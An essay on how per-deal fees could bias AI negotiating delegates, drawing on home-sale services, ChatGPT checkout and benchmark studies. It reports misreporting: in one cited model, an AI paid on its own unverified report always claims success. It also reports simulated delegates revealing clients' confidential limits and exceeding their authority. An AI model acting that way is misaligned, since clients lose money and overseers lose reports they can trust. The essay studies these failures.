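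Logs also help if they record the right things. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's new payment tool for AI delegates, records what the user authorized with each approval, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. This record can show whether the user agreed to buy a $100 pair of shoes. To find out whether the delegate served the user well, an investigator would also need to know which other shops it considered and why it ranked them as it did. The company holds that information and may not want to share it.

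Scale could make the conflict worse, because a company has a reason to pursue gains that an individual agent would ignore. For example, a service might earn a flat $2,000 when a buyer completes a purchase. Say that asking for $10,000 off the price carries a 5 percent risk of losing the house, and that 70 percent of buyers who lose a house later buy another through the service. The company then loses an average of $600 in fees per lost house, so asking for the discount costs it an average of $30, while the buyer has a 95 percent chance of saving $10,000. Few human agents would risk a client's goodwill by giving worse advice for $30. But a company with 10,000 such buyers a year would make $300,000 more if its software never asked. The company could also run experiments on its customers to learn which wording makes them most likely to accept, while a human agent has to rely on experience and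 intuition.

A company's setting also applies to every client. Human agents vary in how scrupulous they are, and an owner can ask neighbors which ones to trust. If one delegate handled 100,000 sales of $300,000 houses and its advice lowered the price by 1 percent, owners would lose $300 million, and they couldn't discover the loss by comparing their experiences, since they had all received the same advice. But correcting that one setting would help all of them. Whether an AI delegate's conflict is easier to control than a human agent's therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can run the tests, because the company has the data whether or not they can.

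### What AI services charge

Services for buying and selling homes already use several of these fees. Homa is a licensed brokerage that represents buyers in Florida and Texas. Its AI tools search listings, summarize documents and suggest what to offer, and Homa pays local agents by the hour to show houses. It still supplies a human broker, partly so that the seller's agent doesn't keep the whole commission (Real Estate News, 2025). Homa collects the buyer's side of the commission and passes most of it to the buyer at closing.

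Homa originally kept a flat fee, which Real Estate News reported as $1,195 in December 2025. Javaherian, the chief executive, put it at $2,000 in FOX 26 Houston's *AI is enabling some homebuyers to skip the realtor*. By June 2026, when Homa entered Texas, it kept about 1 percent of the price if the seller offered 3 percent, according to Axios' *Homa brings AI-powered homebuying to Texas* (2026). On its first Texas purchase, a $324,000 house in Austin, 1 percent comes to $3,240.

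With the change, Homa earns an extra $100 for each extra $10,000 the buyer pays, but its stake in completing the purchase is more than thirty times as large. Homa suggests in its announcement that buyers can use the rebate to make a stronger offer. This may be good advice in a crowded market, but a stronger offer also makes Homa more likely to earn its fee. Licensed agents negotiate every offer, so the fee would affect the software mainly through its price suggestions. Homa says it trained its AI on the Texas market. If the training data contained mostly winning bids, the suggestions would tend to be high, since losing bids are usually lower.

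Ridley charges sellers either in advance or at closing. *Ridley Real Estate Reviews 2026* (2026), published by its competitor Beycome, lists the terms on Ridley's website as of October 2026. Beycome sells a basic listing that includes help with offers from an AI assistant, and represents buyers for 1 percent of the price or $1,499, whichever is more.

| Service | Fee | When due | Change in fee if the price is $10,000 higher |
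|---|---|---|---|
| Homa, original terms | $1,195 to $2,000 | Closing | None |
| Homa, June 2026 | About 1% | Closing | $100 more |
| Beycome, for buyers | 1%, at least $1,499 | Closing | $100 more on most homes |
| Ridley Pro | $3,999 | In advance | None |
| Ridley Pro Pay Later | $5,999 | Closing | None |
| Beycome Basic, for sellers | From $99 | In advance | None |

Ridley's two Pro plans provide the same service, with AI tools and a licensed agent who negotiates. Pay Later costs $2,000 more but is due only if the home sells, so it brings Ridley more on average when the chance of a sale is above two in three. Unlike the other plan, it also gives Ridley a reason to want an early closing. The 12-month exclusive agreement should weaken this incentive, because if a buyer walks away in the first month, Ridley still has 11 months to find another. Comparing prices and waiting times under the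 two plans would be a useful test of the completion fee's effect, although sellers who can't pay in advance may also be in more of a hurry.

Beycome Basic comes closer to an AI delegate without a completion fee, since software helps with offers and Beycome charges nothing at closing. But Beycome may still have an incentive to close deals, because it also owns a title company that handles closings in six states and presumably earns more when more sales close.

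Companies have tried completion fees on a larger scale in shopping assistants. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy from shops inside the chatbot. As in a home sale, the seller paid the fee. The shop was charged a small amount on each completed purchase, and the shopper paid nothing extra. Shopify merchants were to pay 4 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*.

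OpenAI said the fee did not influence product results. But when several shops sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they had Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. It said this was for convenience, which is plausible because a shopper may prefer to pay in one tap, but favoring shops with Instant Checkout could also earn OpenAI more in fees. If one shop sold a pair of shoes for $100 with Instant Checkout and another sold the same pair for $97 without it, a sale by the first shop would earn OpenAI $4 and cost the shopper an extra $3. Buyers' agents who avoided homes with low commissions faced a similar choice, with much more money at stake.

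The experiment was short because few merchants joined and users seldom bought anything. By March 2026 OpenAI was moving purchases to apps run by partners such as Instacart and Expedia (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*). In November it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI delegates pay for purchases the user approves. The first version is for American subscribers to its Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't plan to charge transaction fees at first (UA.News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for purchases via AI agents*), so its income comes from the subscription. This gives it a reason to keep users satisfied but no direct reason to complete a particular sale. A later fee would matter more if users stopped approving each purchase, and OpenAI expects them eventually to set spending limits and let the delegate buy within them.

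### Contracts for AI delegates

Payment in advance doesn't reward a good result from either a human agent or an AI delegate. The British consumer group Which? (2020) noted the same drawback in online estate agents' fixed fees. An AI company that already has its money gains most by spending little on computing. The contract could partly address this by specifying the model and a minimum amount of computing, both of which can be confirmed from the company's records.

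A client could also pay the same fee if the delegate recommends walking away. In the waiting rule, this makes *W* equal to *F*, so the company loses nothing when a deal fails. But the company could then collect the fee by recommending refusal every time. Paying only after an agreed number of serious offers would limit that, though someone has to decide which offers are serious.

A fee tied to savings gives the delegate a stronger reason to bargain. Suppose a seller first quotes $30,000 for a car, the delegate gets the price down to $28,000, and the company takes 20 percent of the savings. With the same 2 percent risk of losing the deal, asking for a further discount is worthwhile for the company if the discount exceeds about $41. But if the company chooses which quote counts as the original price, it can inflate the savings by finding an expensive one. Ridley's advertised saving of $43,639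 per seller shows how much depends on the comparison, because the full traditional commission on a $400,000 house is only $24,000. Ridley's sellers may own more expensive homes, but Beycome could not check how Ridley calculated the figure.

Customer-service software raises a similar problem when its maker charges for each complaint it resolves. Customers stop writing whether they get a refund or give up, and the maker would like to count both cases as resolved. In Su's model, an AI system that earns a bonus based on its own unverified report always reports success. A firm buying the service would do better to pay only when the customer confirms the result or a sample of cases passes an independent check.

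OpenAI used a simpler safeguard, refunding its checkout fee if the shopper returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. A refund discourages the company from selling people things they will send back, but it doesn't help a shopper who keeps the product and never learns that they paid too much. It would be harder to use for houses, which buyers can't return.

Economists are also working on contracts for choices a client can't see. Su describes a design by Saig and colleagues that removes the incentive to substitute a weaker model when the client pays by the amount of text produced. Sreenivas and Larson work out how pay should rise with results when the AI system chooses both its model and its computing budget. Velasevic and colleagues study services that a client can leave at any time after seeing how well they perform. The right to leave helps a client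 more over a year of weekly purchases than in the sale of one house, where the client may not discover a bad deal until after it closes.

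## What tests of AI negotiators show

A company that earns a fee for each deal its AI delegate completes has a reason to want deals that the client should refuse. But a delegate may accept bad deals even without a fee, because it miscalculates, reveals too much or settles too early. Researchers have measured these mistakes in thousands of simulated negotiations but have hardly begun to test whether completion fees make them worse.

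### Deals that break the client's instructions

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on simulated disputes and sales called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The delegate might be seeking a refund or selling a bicycle. The client gives it a limit it must never cross and a range in which it must ask before accepting. Some clients have documents the delegate may share only with permission. The delegate has ten turns, and a fixed program plays the other side, so every model faces the same opponent. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal is available and the delegate should walk away.

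Liu counted a negotiation as a "faithful success" only if the delegate reached the right outcome, stayed within its limit and authority, and revealed nothing confidential. Across 1,435 test scenarios, the models' success rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92 percent, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built.

The models reached 13,755 agreements, and in 48 percent of them the delegate broke at least one of these duties. The most common breach was telling the other side the client's limit, which happened in about a third of all negotiations. Liu's figures for each model imply that the client should have refused only about 8 percent of the agreements, because they were worse than the limit. Two small Qwen models account for nearly half of those. When the client tightened the limit partway through, 15 percent of the agreements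 reached afterward were worse than the new limit, mostly because the delegate had kept to the old one.

Revealing the client's limit can cost the client money even if the delegate never goes below it. In one scenario, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Her delegate asked for $165, but added that she would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, which was her limit. They settled at $145. A seller's agent would make the same mistake by telling the first buyer the lowest price the owner would accept. The opponent in Liu's test always exploits this information, but Liu notes that today's AI negotiators often don't, so the loss may be smaller in practice.

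Liu also scored the terms of each deal, with 0 for the client's limit and 1 for the best terms a faithful delegate could get. If an owner's limit were $290,000 and the best available price $310,000, a sale at $300,000 would score 0.5. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the best model averaged 0.32 and the rule-following program 0.70, so a delegate can obey every instruction and still get a poor price.

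Faithful success doesn't measure that loss, so one of Liu's more reassuring results doesn't show that the models resisted pressure to settle early. The success rate hardly changed when the other side falsely claimed that its offer was about to expire. But a delegate that rushed to take a poor offer just above the limit could still have counted as a success if it asked the client before accepting, because Liu's simulated client approves any offer that meets the limit.

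Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and ran the tested models with step-by-step reasoning off or set low. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Losses and delay in supply contracts

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI delegates, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including commercial ones. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 40 or 80 units, but the seller doesn't. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and each extra round reduces what the deal is worth to them.

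Liang and Xu compared the results with a theoretical optimum, the outcome if both sides calculated perfectly but the seller had to infer the buyer's demand from how the buyer bargained. The table covers the 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The baseline models are older and weaker than the others.

| Models | Deals reached | Average rounds | Share of possible joint gain | Share left after the cost of delay | Deals that lost money for one side |
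|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Theoretical optimum | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |

The loss-making deals are the ones a client should most clearly refuse, and Liang and Xu had told every delegate to reject them. A buyer who expects to sell at most 40 units at $60 each should never pay more than $2,400, however many units the seller offers. In 109 of the 138 cases Liang and Xu analyzed, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

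Two older models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made nearly all of these deals. GPT-4o-mini made them in 36 percent of its negotiations, but it took 3.4 rounds to agree, which is longer than average. That looks more like bad arithmetic than eagerness to close. A company could prevent most such deals by having ordinary software check the profit before the delegate accepts.

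The stronger models' main problem was delay, whereas a completion fee would encourage speed. Their delegates found nearly all of the possible gain but took more than twice as many rounds as necessary to reach the best outcome. How much the delay reduced their payoffs depends on the experiment's steep penalties, which cut a side's payoff by 10, 30 or 60 percent for each extra round. Real AI delegates can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu present the penalties as a stress test.

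The choice of model affected the buyer's share of the joint gain even when nearly every negotiation ended in a deal. Against the same GPT-5-mini seller, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 52 percent, while a buyer using GPT-5-mini got 42 percent. A company that counted only closings would see no reason to pay for the better model, and the client might not see one either. In Project Deal, a trial at the AI company Anthropic, AI delegates traded employees' real belongings, and the more capable models bought for less and sold for more. According to Liu, the people they traded for didn't notice the difference.

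### Taking the first offer

Some AI delegates stop looking as soon as they have an offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI assistants bought meals or contractors' services from businesses that also used AI. They told each assistant to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. The assistants chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third.

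This doesn't by itself show that customers lost money. A companion test of whether the order of search results mattered used three identical businesses. If the businesses were identical here too, taking the first proposal cost the customer nothing.

Another experiment gives better evidence of harm. When the assistants received 100 search results instead of 3, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may arrive first. They set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so its result may understate what the model can do.

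Newer work suggests that the problem persists. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) found that leading models usually completed negotiations but often accepted poor deals. *PriceBench* (2026) tests how AI booking systems weigh price, quality and brand. It begins by checking whether a model simply takes whichever proposal comes first, because such a model's choices reveal little about its preferences.

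None of the assistants in the Magentic market earned a fee, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes. So if a commercial delegate accepts the first offer, the client can't conclude that the company's per-deal fee is the cause, because the delegate might have done the same if the company had been paid in advance.

### What changes when the stated payoff changes

A search found no trials that told a negotiating model it would earn a commission, or that trained one on closed deals. The prediction that AI delegates settle too readily when they or their makers are paid per completed deal therefore appears to be untested.

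Daydream, an AI shopping service, already receives a 20 percent commission on sales, according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). The article also considers a delegate whose company has a deal with the more expensive of two sellers. Suppose a shopper sets a limit of $100 for a coat, and the delegate buys it for $95 from a shop that pays commission, although another shop sells it for $85. The purchase would pass Liu's check on harmful agreements because it is within the limit, but the shopper would pay $10 more than necessary.

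Su, whose experiment with promised rewards found no detectable effect, also proposes a way to measure how strongly an AI system responds to its contract. The measure, called incentive elasticity, is

elasticity = (percentage change in the result) / (percentage change in the incentive).

Su defines the result as the value of completed tasks per dollar of cost. If raising a bonus by 50 percent raises that value by 2 percent, the elasticity is 0.04. Su recommends changing one incentive on a random selection of tasks and keeping everything else the same, so that differences between the tasks can't explain the effect.

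In Su's computer simulation, the elasticity for a larger bonus was 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.09. Restricting the assistant's permissions had a far larger effect. But Su wrote the rule for how the simulated assistant responds to a bonus, so we can't infer from these figures how a real model would respond.

The experiment with real models is more informative, but it tested a message saying that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success, rather than a completion fee. Given a fixed computing budget, the model completed 52 of 60 tasks with the message and 54 without it. Most of the tasks were so easy that the model nearly always succeeded anyway, so a bonus could do little to improve its results.

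The message also rewarded the model for doing what the user already wanted. A promised bonus can't enable a model to solve a hard scheduling problem, but it might change how soon the model accepts the current offer, since accepting is an easy way to close a deal.

Liang and Xu come closer to testing the effect of pay, because they changed the payoff that each delegate had to maximize. In one setting, an extra round reduced the buyer's payoff by 60 percent and the seller's by 10 percent, and buyers received 40 percent of the joint gain. When Liang and Xu reversed the penalties, buyers received 71 percent. The delegates responded in the expected direction but less than the theory predicts, since the optimal shares for buyers were about 13 and 91 percent.

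In another comparison, removing the penalty for delay lengthened negotiations from 3.4 rounds to 4.0. A payoff written into the instructions can therefore affect how long delegates bargain, as the prediction about completion fees requires. But both delegates knew both penalties, so a patient seller might have demanded more because it knew the buyer was in a hurry. The change in the split therefore doesn't measure the buyer's response alone. Liang and Xu emphasize that the penalties account for 90 percent of the variation their design explains, but that is only about 14 percent of all the variation in how the gain was split.

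Haste didn't always hurt the client. When delay cost 10 percent a round, five of the nine models did better on average as buyers if their instructions overstated that cost, but all nine did best as sellers with the true figure. A completion fee that made a buyer's delegate hurry might therefore occasionally correct its tendency to haggle too long. A good test should measure what the client ends up with as well as how soon the delegate settles.

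### The same sale with two different goals

Researchers can have an AI model sell the same house to the same buyers twice and change only its goal, which they can't do with a human agent. If the results differ, the reason can't be a nicer kitchen or a more patient owner.

A simple version of the test could use the earlier stopping example, with one offer a week between $280,000 and $320,000. In the first run, the delegate's goal is to maximize what the owner keeps, which is 94 percent of the price, minus $300 for each week on the market. In the second run, its goal is to maximize its fee, which is $4,500 due only at closing, and each week there is a small chance that the owner gives up on selling.

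A delegate that pursued the owner's goal perfectly would sell for about $317,500 on average, and one that pursued the fee perfectly would take the first offer, averaging $300,000. The second delegate would leave the owner about $14,000 worse off after the costs of waiting. The gap would probably be smaller with real models, because they pursue neither goal perfectly.

If a researcher tells a model to maximize a fee and it does, that mainly shows that the model follows instructions. Few companies would tell a delegate to ignore its client. In a more realistic test, the researcher would tell the delegate in both runs to serve the owner, and add in only one of them that the company earns $4,500 if the house sells.

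| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| With the fee, the delegate accepts lower offers and the owner keeps less | The prediction is right for this model and this way of introducing the fee |
| The owner keeps about the same in both runs, though the delegate does respond when the weekly cost changes | The prediction is wrong for this model and this way of introducing the fee |
| The delegate takes the first offer in both runs | The test can't detect an effect, because the delegate already settles as early as possible |
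| With the fee, the delegate sells sooner but the owner keeps as much or more | The fee changes the delegate's conduct without harming the owner |

The second result would count against the prediction only if the margin of error were small. If the price difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of $11,600 across sales, about 120 pairs would give a four-in-five chance of detecting an average gap of $3,000, or 1 percent of the price.

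Liu plans to release the code for SovereignNegotiation-Bench, so another researcher could add a sentence about a fee to each delegate's instructions and rerun the scenarios. The main comparison should use Liu's score for the terms of the deal, since a delegate can achieve faithful success at a poor price. Su's elasticity could not measure the effect of introducing a $4,500 fee, because a percentage change from zero is undefined, but it could measure the effect of later doubling that fee.

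### Telling a model about pay and training it on pay

A sentence about pay can influence a model only while it is in the text the model reads, and the model may ignore it, especially if earlier training taught it to put the user first. Even direct instructions about loyalty have limited effect. Liu gave one model a checklist of its duties, with no significant effect on faithful success. Liu also tried instructions based on *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), which addresses the same problem of a delegate whose opponent flatters or pressures it. The model then broke fewer duties, but it reached a deal in only 26 percent of scenarios, down from 59 percent, and its rate of faithful success fell by 7 percentage points.

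Training on closed deals changes the model itself, so a habit of accepting low offers would remain even if the instructions changed. A model could therefore pass every test that adds a commission to its instructions and still give hasty advice because of how the company trained it.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes sample transcripts in which training improved a model's bargaining. The model was selling an item listed at $34.99 to three possible buyers. Before training, it pursued the buyer who opened with $10.50, slightly more than the others bid, and never contacted one who could have paid $40.11. After reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for good results, it tried the list price on all three buyers before choosing one. Sample transcripts are limited evidence, but if training can teach a model to keep looking for a better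 buyer, rewarding it for each closed deal could plausibly teach it to stop looking.

To test that, a researcher could train two copies of one model on the same practice sales, rewarding one for closing and the other for how much the owner keeps. Both would then sell the same new houses under identical instructions that didn't mention fees. If the copy trained on closings left owners with less, the difference in reward would be the likely cause. Comparing both with an untrained third copy would show whether training had made the first worse or the second better. The practice sales should include owners who give up and leave, as real clients do, because a model is unlikely to learn to rush if it never loses a client by waiting.
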